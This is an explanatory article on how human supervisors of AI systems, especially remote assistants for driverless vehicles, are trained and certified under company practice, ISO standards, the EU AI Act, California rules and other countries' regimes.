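# Certifying the people who supervise AI systems

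## What does it mean to certify a person to supervise an AI system?

To certify a person to supervise an AI system is to state formally that they have met a stated standard. The statement comes from an identifiable issuer, which may be a government agency, an independent body or the supervisor's own employer. Supervisors watch the system, review its outputs, override it or stop it. Many deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own work rather than the companies that built it, assign people to this role. Railways, air traffic control and nuclear power have certified their operators for decades. Certifying supervisors of AI systems is newer, although the EU's AI Act requires that competent people oversee high-risk systems.

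Waymo, which runs the leading American robotaxi service, calls some of its supervisors remote assistance agents. About 70 of them are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car could use help getting round an obstacle, it sends a request to a free agent who holds Waymo's certification for that kind of request. The agent looks at the scene and suggests a path, which the car follows or rejects. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next request from any car. All this takes seconds. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo adds that the cars settle the vast majority of their requests before an agent has answered.

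Waymo's agents may not steer or brake a car, and they do not watch any car between requests. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to driving, which lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from the traffic lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, towing and dealings with the police. Even for the simplest requests, such as checking whether a car is clean, an agent needs a driver's licence and must have passed Waymo's own test for that task.

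Even an agent who can only advise a car may need certifying, because the agent's judgement matters to safety if the car can act on bad advice. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in February 2026 claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the office cites a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car that casts doubt on this claim. The job also differs between companies under much the same title. Tesla's remote operators can send a car direct commands, starting from a standstill and within limits on speed, while Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, lets its specialists give only information and advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the senator also found significant variation in operators' qualifications.

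### The supervising roles

Remote assistance is one of at least five supervising roles, and they make different demands on a person.

- A continuous monitor watches a running system and decides, without any prompt, when to step in. People do this badly over long stretches, because vigilance fades, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026).
- A reviewer of single decisions checks outputs one at a time. In an example from the same paper, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans and gives a probability, and a radiologist accepts or overrides each finding.
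- A remote assistant answers when the system asks for help. There is no long watch to keep, but the assistant has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene very quickly.
- A fallback driver sits in the vehicle, monitors it and takes over the driving when the automation cannot continue. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025), the state's motor vehicle department, mention such a person. With nobody at the wheel, Senator Markey's office argues, the safeguards on remote assistance have to be far more rigorous.
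- A holder of the power to stop can take the whole system out of use. In the radiology example this is the clinical lead, who suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor. On a factory floor it may be whoever stands next to the stop button.

One person can fill several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues treat the radiologist as both a user and an overseer of the tool, which seems harmless. Other combinations can create conflicting duties. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe a human-resources manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

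Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from "systemic" oversight, where someone looks for problems across many cases, such as a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. A radiologist who catches an error on one scan has not shown that they can spot a decline over six months of scans. A certificate that said only "qualified to oversee medical AI" would not specify which kind of oversight the holder was qualified to do.

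### What a certificate contains

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. It sets rules for the certifying body and leaves the content of each occupation's test to a separate "scheme". The third edition, ISO (2026), defines the scope of a certification as the specific jobs, roles or functions that the certified person can perform competently. A public draft of that edition, ISO (2025), lists what a certificate and its scheme must contain, though the final wording may differ. The table compares the draft's requirements with what Tesla told Senator Markey about its remote operators.

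| Part | Draft ISO standard | Tesla remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Name and a unique identifier | An operator who has finished classroom and behind-the-wheel training |
| Issuer | The certification body, with contact details | Tesla, through a team lead's evaluation and a sign-off |
| Scope | The functions the person can perform, with any conditions and limits | Answering help requests from vehicles in live service |
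| Standard | A reference to the scheme and, where relevant, its version | A passing score; Tesla's answer on training gives no figure |
| Test | Written, oral, practical or observational examination | An evaluation after training, then simulated cases and a second evaluation |
| Validity | Start date and expiry date | No expiry date in the answer on training; random audits of past requests |
| Withdrawal | Criteria laid down in the scheme | Temporary removal for a knowledge gap; immediate removal, and possibly dismissal, for a positive drug or alcohol test |

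Tesla's arrangement has most of the parts of a certification, including audits of real work, which many paper certificates lack. Its weakest part is the standard, because an outsider who knows neither the pass mark nor the simulated cases cannot tell what a pass proves.

ISO also distinguishes between qualification and competence, which job advertisements tend to conflate. A qualification is demonstrated education, training or work experience. Competence is the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, and an examination is supposed to measure it. Proof of attending a course on AI oversight is therefore evidence of a qualification, but it doesn't show whether the holder would catch a wrong output.

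### Licence, third-party certificate and employer's authorisation

A state licence is issued by a public authority, which can revoke it, and is valid regardless of the holder's employer. The driver's licence that Waymo and Aurora require is one example, though it is an odd fit because their remote staff do not drive. Aurora says the licence lets it look up an applicant's driving record and exclude people with serious offences. The licence therefore serves largely as a background check, though it also gives some evidence of road knowledge. It need not come from the country where the cars run. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo accepts a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise.

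A third-party certificate, the kind that ISO/IEC 17024 governs, is valuable because its issuer is independent of the candidate. Under the draft, the people who decide on a certification must not have trained or examined the candidate. A body that both trains and certifies must treat that combination as a threat to its impartiality and document how it eliminates or minimises the threat. It may not require candidates to take its own course if an equivalent course exists elsewhere. ISO supports such schemes because they compensate for differences in education and training and make it easier for workers to move between jobs. It also concedes that other forms of qualification suit some situations better.

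An employer's authorisation is permission to supervise a particular system in a particular use. This is what Waymo means when it calls an agent "certified". The employer knows the system and sees the supervisor's work every day, as no outside examiner can. But it also trains the supervisor, writes and marks the test, and needs someone to work the night shift. By ISO's reasoning, combining these roles creates a strong conflict of interest, although its standard binds only certification bodies, and even they may certify their own staff if they adopt procedures to stay impartial.

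A supervisor can hold all three. A Waymo agent has a public licence and several internal authorisations, and an independent certificate could be added between them. What each layer should cover depends on what a competent supervisor has to know.

### The four parts of competence

A supervisor first needs knowledge of the field. A physician with long experience of a disease will more readily notice that a system has misdiagnosed it than a physician who has rarely seen it. Existing professional licences already test this knowledge, which does not depend on whether AI is involved.

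Knowledge of an AI system is separate from expertise in the field where it is used. An excellent radiologist may not know which kinds of bleed an AI tool for reading scans tends to miss, or what its probability score means. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight increasingly requires this kind of technical competence, including an understanding of how a model behaves and fails.

A supervisor also needs skill in monitoring and intervening, which means noticing a cue, judging whether it is serious enough to act on, and taking the right action. Waymo's agents, for instance, have instructions to escalate when the connection to a car becomes slow, so they must recognise the delay and stop treating the picture on the screen as current. The main threat to this skill is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues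 adopt a definition from psychologists, who describe the bias as using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that it becomes more likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to direct attention elsewhere. After a long run without bad consequences, the habit can develop into what researchers call learned carelessness. This complicates certification, because a supervisor might pass a test of vigilance and then lose the skill within months precisely because the system has given no trouble.

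The last part is local knowledge, which is what the supervisor knows about one setting's terrain or patients, its procedures, and the system's past failures there. Waymo trains its agents in the Philippines on local road rules, and Tesla tries to recruit people who already know the local driving laws. In a hospital, the equivalent might be knowing whom to call to have the scanning tool suspended.

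### What a certificate can attest

Sterz and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what has to be true of a person who can reliably do that. They define a supervisor as effective if and only if four conditions hold. Competence is not one of the four, but it matters, on their account, because it helps a person meet these more basic conditions, so an incompetent supervisor is unlikely to be effective.

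The first condition is causal power, the ability to influence the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button or a workplace that routinely ignores objections. Waymo's agents can help a hesitating car on its way but cannot prevent an imminent collision, which Waymo says is not their job. A certificate can attest that a person knows how to use the controls, but the deployer determines whether the controls work, whether management backs the person using them, and how much time that person has to act. A supervisor with a split second to override an output may have no power in practice.

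Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risk and an action that would reduce it. Examinations suit this condition better than the others because all four parts of competence contribute to it. But a test assesses only the supervisor, not whether the relevant information is available, which depends on logs, alerts and screen design. Gaube and colleagues ask about availability first, and then whether the overseer detects the information and interprets it correctly.

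Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Sleep deprivation and intoxication destroy it, and boredom can too. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An issuer can screen for lasting impairments, but not for whether someone will be rested, sober and alert on a given day. At May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, each remote agent answers questions about rest and sobriety before starting a shift, and site managers assess the agent's fitness for that day's work. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks, while Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, so two people with identical certificates could be in quite different states by the end of a shift.

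Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to certify. The supervisor has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour. Such a person could meet the other three conditions and pass any exam. A code of conduct and a criminal-record check will catch some people with bad intentions. More ordinary failures come from the job itself. For example, a supervisor who must write a report for every override may let a doubtful output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

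Sterz and colleagues list sixteen example factors that help or hinder the four conditions. Five concern the technical design of the system, five the working environment, and six the supervisor. Of those six, training and domain expertise are natural things for a certificate to cover, while exhaustion and motivation can change from week to week. The list is illustrative, and the links it draws between factors and conditions rest more on argument and earlier psychology than on measurement. The count is therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that much of effective oversight depends on things no examiner can assess.

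On the same account, a person is morally responsible for the outcome if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If a deployer gives a certified supervisor too little time or authority, that person is therefore not morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. Certifying the supervisor could strengthen that illusion.

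An issuer could try to close part of the gap by writing working conditions into the certificate. The draft ISO standard allows for "validity conditions and limitations" in the scope, so a certificate might be valid only while the supervisor has authority to stop the system and watches no more than a set number of vehicles. Someone would then have to check that these conditions are met. An outside body can't see the shift roster unless the deployer shares it, and if the deployer does the checking, it is reviewing a roster it drew up itself.

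## What does the law require of people who oversee AI?

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed general law on the subject, requires overseers to be competent but not certified. It sets no examination for them, names no body to examine them and does not require them to register. The certificates in the Act are for products. An independent testing body can certify a high-risk AI system, and an importer must then keep a copy of the certificate for ten years.

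The Act's "high-risk" category has two parts. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, and AI that serves a safety function in those products can count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the deployer and the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name.

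### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 binds the provider. It must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text, under which the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

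- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Legally, this list describes what the product must make possible, though it reads like a syllabus for an overseers' exam. A provider can meet the last item by fitting a working stop button. Whether anyone would press it in time depends on the deployer and the overseer.

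The item on automation bias covers only awareness of the tendency, not resistance to it. Professionals are prone to this bias. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. We can't tell from that figure whether a warning about the bias would have helped them.

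Overseers will learn most of what they know about a system from the provider's instructions for use. Article 13 requires these to state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, and the oversight measures the provider has planned. But the provider may not know enough to write them well. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through the Act's requirements with developers and compliance staff at a bank. They consider a recruitment tool that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. If the model's maker withholds technical details, the tool's provider cannot pass them on, and the recruiter may struggle to oversee the tool properly, because training cannot supply the missing details.

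### The duty to assign competent people

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An outside examiner could attest to the competence and training at most. The authority and support come from the employer. Authority here is roughly the causal power that Sterz and colleagues describe.

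The Act does not define how much competence is "necessary", and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures. The instructions for use are the most likely guide, because Article 26(1) obliges deployers to follow them. This ties the required competence to the particular system. If one company's tool needs close checking and another's does not, the two could set quite different standards for the same job title and both comply.

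A deployer could offer an overseer's certificate as evidence of competence, but the Act gives the certificate no special weight. By contrast, if a provider follows a harmonised standard (a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to support EU law), the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

Article 27 will require some deployers to assess an AI system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use most Annex III systems, and to deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight, but it does not have to state the overseers' qualifications. The deployer must notify an authority of the results.

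Bauer reads Article 14 as requiring a human who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. He cites the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, under which adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. Bauer thinks that authorities will struggle to check for this ability, because an inspector can see only that the deployer assigned and trained someone, which he calls "a poor proxy" for being able to override the system.

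His alternative is a financial pledge. A company that sells human backup for an AI system promises to pay if the work fails and the client can prove it. If the work is worth €100,000 and the client can prove a failure half the time, the pledge must be at least €200,000 to cover the client's loss on average. In general, it must be at least *v*/*θ*, where *v* is the value of the work and *θ* is the chance of proving a failure. This chance falls if the AI that checks the work relies on the same underlying model as the AI that produced it, because the two share some of their errors. The company must also be able to afford the pledge, and a court must be willing to enforce it in full. If a court awarded only the actual loss of €100,000, no enforceable pledge would be large enough to separate companies with capable overseers from those without.

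Bauer's argument is ingenious, but it is a model calibrated from legal sources, and he knows of no court that has yet accepted the interest such a pledge would protect. He also discloses that he runs a compliance firm. His claim that a provider can certify this ability only by the pledge seems too strong, because a deployer could also test it by planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches.

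### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets its strictest requirements for overseers in remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras flag a visitor as someone on a banned list, at least two such people must each confirm the match before staff turn the visitor away because of it.

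The system must also be able to log who verified each result, along with the time of use, the database and the input that produced the match. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An inspector could therefore find out who confirmed a false match and ask what training they had. Other high-risk systems must keep logs too, but Article 12 does not require those logs to identify the overseer.

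A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers trust the system for the same reasons. The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty. A separate rule still forbids police forces from relying solely on the system's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person.

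### What the 2026 amendment changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26(2), but it weakened Article 4, which covers the AI literacy of staff at all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their systems. The old version required measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The adopted text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that employers need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

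It is now much harder than under the old wording to argue that an employer must find out whether its staff have learned enough. An employer that runs a sensible course probably complies even if some staff learn little from it. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms in particular. The Omnibus leaves more of the work to the Commission and national governments, which are to support employers and could draw on existing competence frameworks. The two frameworks given as examples are for citizens in general and for primary and secondary schools, so neither is likely to help much with supervising a medical scanner.

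The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. One stated reason is that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. As of October 2026, Article 4 is the only one of these provisions that applies.

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; new wording since 27 July 2026 |
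| Article 14(4) | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that overseers can understand, override and stop | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14(5) | Providers and deployers of remote biometric identification | Two competent people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |

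Even after these dates, many existing systems will stay outside the rules, because the high-risk duties apply to a system that was already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. A company that buys a recruitment tool in mid-2027 and keeps using the same version may therefore never come under Article 26(2). Public authorities and their providers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

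When AI is high-risk because it forms part of a car, train or aircraft, the Act also leaves nearly all the requirements to the laws on those products. So the competence required of remote staff for driverless vehicles depends on transport rules, such as California's.

The Omnibus has moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14 and several of the provider's other duties, but need not reflect Article 26. A factory worker may therefore get a robot designed for human oversight, although the AI Act does not require the factory to choose a competent overseer. Ordinary workplace-safety law still applies.

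For products such as medical devices, the Commission may limit Article 14 and other requirements where the law governing the product protects people at least as well. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still have to assign competent overseers.

### The standards that should fill in the details

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published its edition of the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). As recently as December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) still referred to a planned standard that combined oversight with logging and transparency. It offers practical recommendations for use until the European standards are ready.

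DIN has published the draft's table of contents, which groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has headings on how quickly someone must react, overload, reviewing who has been assigned to oversight, and testing for automation bias.

Only one heading mentions competency requirements, and it applies to people who review biometric matches. The corresponding heading for overseers in general is about training material. This fits the intended readership. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The headings suggest that the finished standard will specify what providers should teach overseers, but not the level of competence that the overseer of a credit-scoring system, for example, has to reach.

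The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists it as a draft open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. As its title indicates, it offers guidance on good practice, but a certification body would need firmer requirements to pass or fail a candidate.

The Commission may give the first official explanation of "necessary competence". The Omnibus adds Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but sets no deadline for the guidelines on that article.

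Europe has drafted a competence standard for at least one AI occupation, the professional AI ethicist. The comment period on the draft closed in December 2025, and publication is due in July 2027 (iTeh Standards, *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists*, 2025). A similar standard for people who oversee AI would give certification bodies criteria for examining candidates.

### Other countries' general rules

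Britain regulates human oversight of AI through data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires safeguards for significant decisions about people made without "meaningful human involvement". The data protection regulator has long held that a reviewer's involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. British law therefore addresses competence indirectly, since it may treat a company's decisions as fully automated if its reviewers merely approve everything.

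South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to have people manage and supervise it. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) also dates from January 2026. It recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions in advance, and that those people be trained. Neither requires supervisors to be personally certified.

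### The certificates on sale

Professional associations sell certificates in AI governance. The best known is probably the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP. Its syllabus covers the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, and how organisations should govern the development and use of AI. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers one AI certificate for experienced auditors and another for experienced security managers.

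These multiple-choice examinations suit people who write or audit an organisation's oversight policy, and passing one shows knowledge of how AI systems fail and what the law requires. But the exams do not test whether candidates can notice a wrong output from a running system and override it in time. They also do not cover the particular system a candidate will supervise, which is the main focus of Article 26(2) and the provider's instructions. An employer that hires a certified governance professional as an overseer would still have to train and test that person on its own system.

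## How are supervisors of driverless vehicles certified?

The AI Act leaves "necessary competence" undefined, but California has specified what it means for people who supervise driverless vehicles. Its rules date from 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes them as the most comprehensive in the United States. The rules leave training, testing and most certification to the company that runs the vehicles. The state issues individual permits only to people who can drive the vehicle themselves, either from the front seat or remotely.

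The rules cover a sizeable industry. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, counts 36 companies permitted to test vehicles with a driver inside and six permitted to test them without one.

### Three jobs

A safety operator sits in the driver's seat while the vehicle drives itself. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, this person is called a test driver and is expected to monitor the road, the vehicle and the automated system, ready to take over immediately. Operators' attention fades, as it does in any long monitoring task. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking away from the road.

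A remote driver steers, brakes, accelerates or changes gear in real time from another place. A remote assistant advises a vehicle that keeps driving itself. The assistant can give the vehicle information, set it a new goal, or alert it that it needs to come to a safe stop.

Which certificate a remote worker needs depends on whether they drive or advise, and the difference is sometimes small. A remote assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. Presumably this still counts as assistance because the software applies the brakes, although a passenger might not notice the difference. Tesla's operators, who can send direct commands to a car from a standstill, would probably have to qualify as remote drivers to do so in California.

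Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph is harder to classify. The agent is assisting if they only trigger the move and the car finds its own way, but driving if they control the car's path and speed. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV rewrote both definitions after industry comments to match those of SAE International, the engineering body behind the widely used levels of driving automation.

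### What California requires of each

A test driver needs a state permit, and the company must keep a copy in the vehicle. To qualify, the driver must have held a valid licence for the previous three years and, in that time, had no more than one point for traffic violations and not been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the past ten years rules them out. The company must also enrol its test drivers in a DMV programme that alerts employers to changes in a driver's record.

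The company is responsible for the training. An experienced driver must teach the newcomer, behind the wheel, what the automated system can and cannot do. The course must include defensive driving and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. It must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the technology, so a beginner should not supervise an early, unreliable version of the software alone.

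The California DMV requires the company to certify that each test driver is competent and to give the date the driver finished the course. The state does not examine drivers itself, and its fees would hardly pay for doing so. The basic application fee of $3,600 covers up to ten vehicles and 20 test drivers, and another $50 covers up to ten more vehicles and 20 more drivers. In effect, the state checks the driver's road record and relies on the company to vouch for the driver's skill with the system. It can punish a company that abuses this trust. According to the California State Assembly, Pony.ai, a developer that now operates in China, lost for a second time its permission to test, over safety violations involving its test drivers.

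Remote drivers also need a state permit and must meet the same driving-record standards because, according to the California DMV, they too can do part or all of the driving. Their licence must cover the type of vehicle they will control.

The company then certifies a remote driver separately for each type of driving task. It first provides foundational training and assesses the driver's knowledge of the automated system, the remote-driving tools and the procedure for escalating a problem. It then trains the driver for the particular task. The company must keep a current list of who may do which task, and must send the DMV a revised course outline within ten business days of any material change.

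The rules require assessments to be good enough to evaluate a person's readiness for the assigned task, but they set no minimum number of hours or pass mark, and they do not require anyone outside the company to be involved. Unlike test drivers, remote drivers do not have to practise recovering from hazards. This is odd because remote drivers face the same hazards through a screen and with a delay.

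Heavy lorries are the exception, because their remote drivers must meet federal standards for commercial drivers, which include tests of knowledge and skill. These drivers must also join a drug and alcohol testing programme and observe limits on working hours, which California State Assembly gives as 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit, although taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after driving for 12 hours in a day. But a company that uses remote drivers for any kind of vehicle must describe how it assesses and reduces fatigue.

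A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and the company's certificate for each type of request. The training clauses are almost identical to those for remote drivers, but an assistant doesn't need a state permit, a clean record or a minimum number of years with a licence. The section on assistants doesn't require an account of fatigue either, although assistants also work shifts in front of a screen.

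California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends both sets of remote-staff rules to vehicles in deployment, so they apply to commercial services as well as tests.

Even good training does not help if too few trained people are on duty. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. The California State Assembly reports that city dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. Since 1 July 2026 companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle but apparently need not be a certified assistant, since the rules also count customer support and dispatching as remote support. Companies must also explain how they decide how many assistants to have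 available, but the rules set no minimum.

### Why assistants have no state permit

The draft that the DMV released for comment in April 2025 would have given assistants a state permit as well. In its comments, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported an individual permit for every remote assistant and remote driver, and argued that they should be available to police officers investigating a crash.

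The California DMV dropped the permit for assistants after other commenters objected that assistants do not drive. They argued that a personal permit exists to give the state a closer view of someone's driving record, and that this record matters less if the vehicle stays in control throughout. The DMV accepted this argument and added that assistants may frequently join and leave a company, so permits would burden the industry unnecessarily.

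The first argument is reasonable if a permit only serves to check driving records. But the state can also use permits to identify who is doing the work, and can withdraw them from people who do it badly. Without permits, an assistant dismissed by one company for poor judgement could start at another the following week, and the new employer might never learn the reason for the dismissal. The argument from turnover seems weak, because high turnover means more beginners, which is a reason to check the workforce more closely.

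Companies must keep each assistant's name, licence number and place of issue on file, so investigators could trace an assistant after a crash. The final text also requires a company to file a form when it removes an assistant from its driverless testing permit, although the section on assistants does not require the company to name them to the DMV. The form may be left over from the abandoned permit.

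### Do they have to know the streets?

Neither remote role requires knowledge of the area where the vehicles operate. The closest requirement is California DMV's rule that a test driver must be able to operate the vehicle safely in all the conditions in which the company tests it. Someone who tests cars in San Francisco must therefore be able to handle steep hills and fog, though the rules do not mention particular streets.

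The requirements for the vehicle are much stricter. Before a company can test an ordinary car without anyone in the driver's seat, it must have driven 50,000 miles in autonomous mode, with a test driver, throughout the conditions in which the car will operate. To add a new area, it must apply to change its permit and complete at least 25,000 such miles. For heavy lorries the figures are 500,000 and 250,000 miles, some of which can be driven in other states. The rules require no further preparation for the assistants who will advise the vehicles in the new area, unless the company decides that the new streets call for a new type of request.

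California addresses one kind of local mistake by regulating the map rather than the person. When an emergency or roadworks force a heavy lorry off its planned route, neither a driver nor anyone working remotely may choose another route using only a commercial mapping program such as Google Maps, because these programs do not show which roads are legal for a lorry of that size. This approach is sensible when the missing knowledge can be put in a database, but it would not help a remote assistant decide whether the crowd on a corner is waiting for a bus or about to walk into the road.

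The company's safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe, must also describe what data assistants receive, how this data supports their awareness of the situation, and the average and maximum delay on the connection. An assistant with a clear picture of the street needs to remember less about it than one with a grainy picture. But the description covers the equipment and training process in general, so it would not show that a particular assistant had never seen a San Francisco cable car.

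### Germany and Japan

Germany requires far more of the individual. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving created the role of technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. A 2022 ordinance sets the qualifications, mainly a degree or a state technician's diploma in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering, a suitable driving licence, and training on the system.

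This job is close to that of a Californian remote assistant, who needs no diploma. An engineer can better interpret a sensor's fault message and understand why the vehicle has stopped. It is less clear that a degree helps anyone judge whether there is room to pass a badly parked van, which is closer to a typical robotaxi request. Requiring a degree also makes supervisors expensive, and a company with few supervisors has an incentive to assign each of them more vehicles.

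Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial. The ordinance treats the person at the remote station as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's duties, and requires a driving licence for that class of vehicle and specific training. The technical supervisor, who needs an engineering qualification, normally doesn't steer. California divides the two roles in a similar way, but sets the higher entry requirements for the driver.

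Japan takes nearly the opposite approach to Germany. Since April 2023 its Road Traffic Act has allowed a company to run a driverless service with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The company must appoint and train a "specified automated operation supervisor", who is on board or at a remote monitoring station. The supervisor does not need a driving licence, because the law does not regard them as a driver. Much of the role concerns what happens after the vehicle stops, for instance after a crash or when police are directing traffic.

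Japan therefore mainly checks the company and its plan for the service. Britain also issues permits for the service. The national government grants them, but in London it needs the consent of the city's transport authority, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

For broadly similar work, Germany requires a technical diploma, California requires a driving licence and Japan requires neither. This is partly because the services differ. A Japanese shuttle on a fixed route through a small town presents fewer problems for its supervisor than a robotaxi in Los Angeles. Still, the three governments seem to have made different guesses about which existing qualification best predicts good supervision, and none of their requirements tests for it directly.

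### Singapore's weeks of training

The companies that run Singapore's driverless shuttles train the safety operators who still ride in them. In The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert*, operators describe their work in Punggol, a residential district where two companies run services. ComfortDelGro, a large transport company, sends all its safety operators to Guangzhou, China, for three weeks of hands-on training. A supervisor at Grab, the ride-hailing company, had a month of training on the vehicles' technical specifications, checks on their working condition, and how to take over manually.

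On the road, an operator has to keep their hands off the wheel but be ready to take control. They record mistakes such as abrupt braking, sharp turns, or indecision about giving way to oncoming traffic, and report them to the engineers after the ride. They also try new versions of the software on a test vehicle before the company installs them on the passenger shuttles. This gives them regular practice in noticing errors, with feedback from people who can look up what the system was doing. A remote assistant who answers a request from an unfamiliar car and never learns how the trip ended gets much less of this kind of practice.

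Operators can learn the system in three weeks in Guangzhou, but they have to learn Singapore's roads, where traffic drives on the other side, by working on them. A ComfortDelGro operator drives the vehicle to its starting point each morning and then rides through the same district all day. The Grab supervisor mentions a smaller adjustment, which was getting used to sitting on the left side of the vehicle and judging its position relative to the traffic around it.

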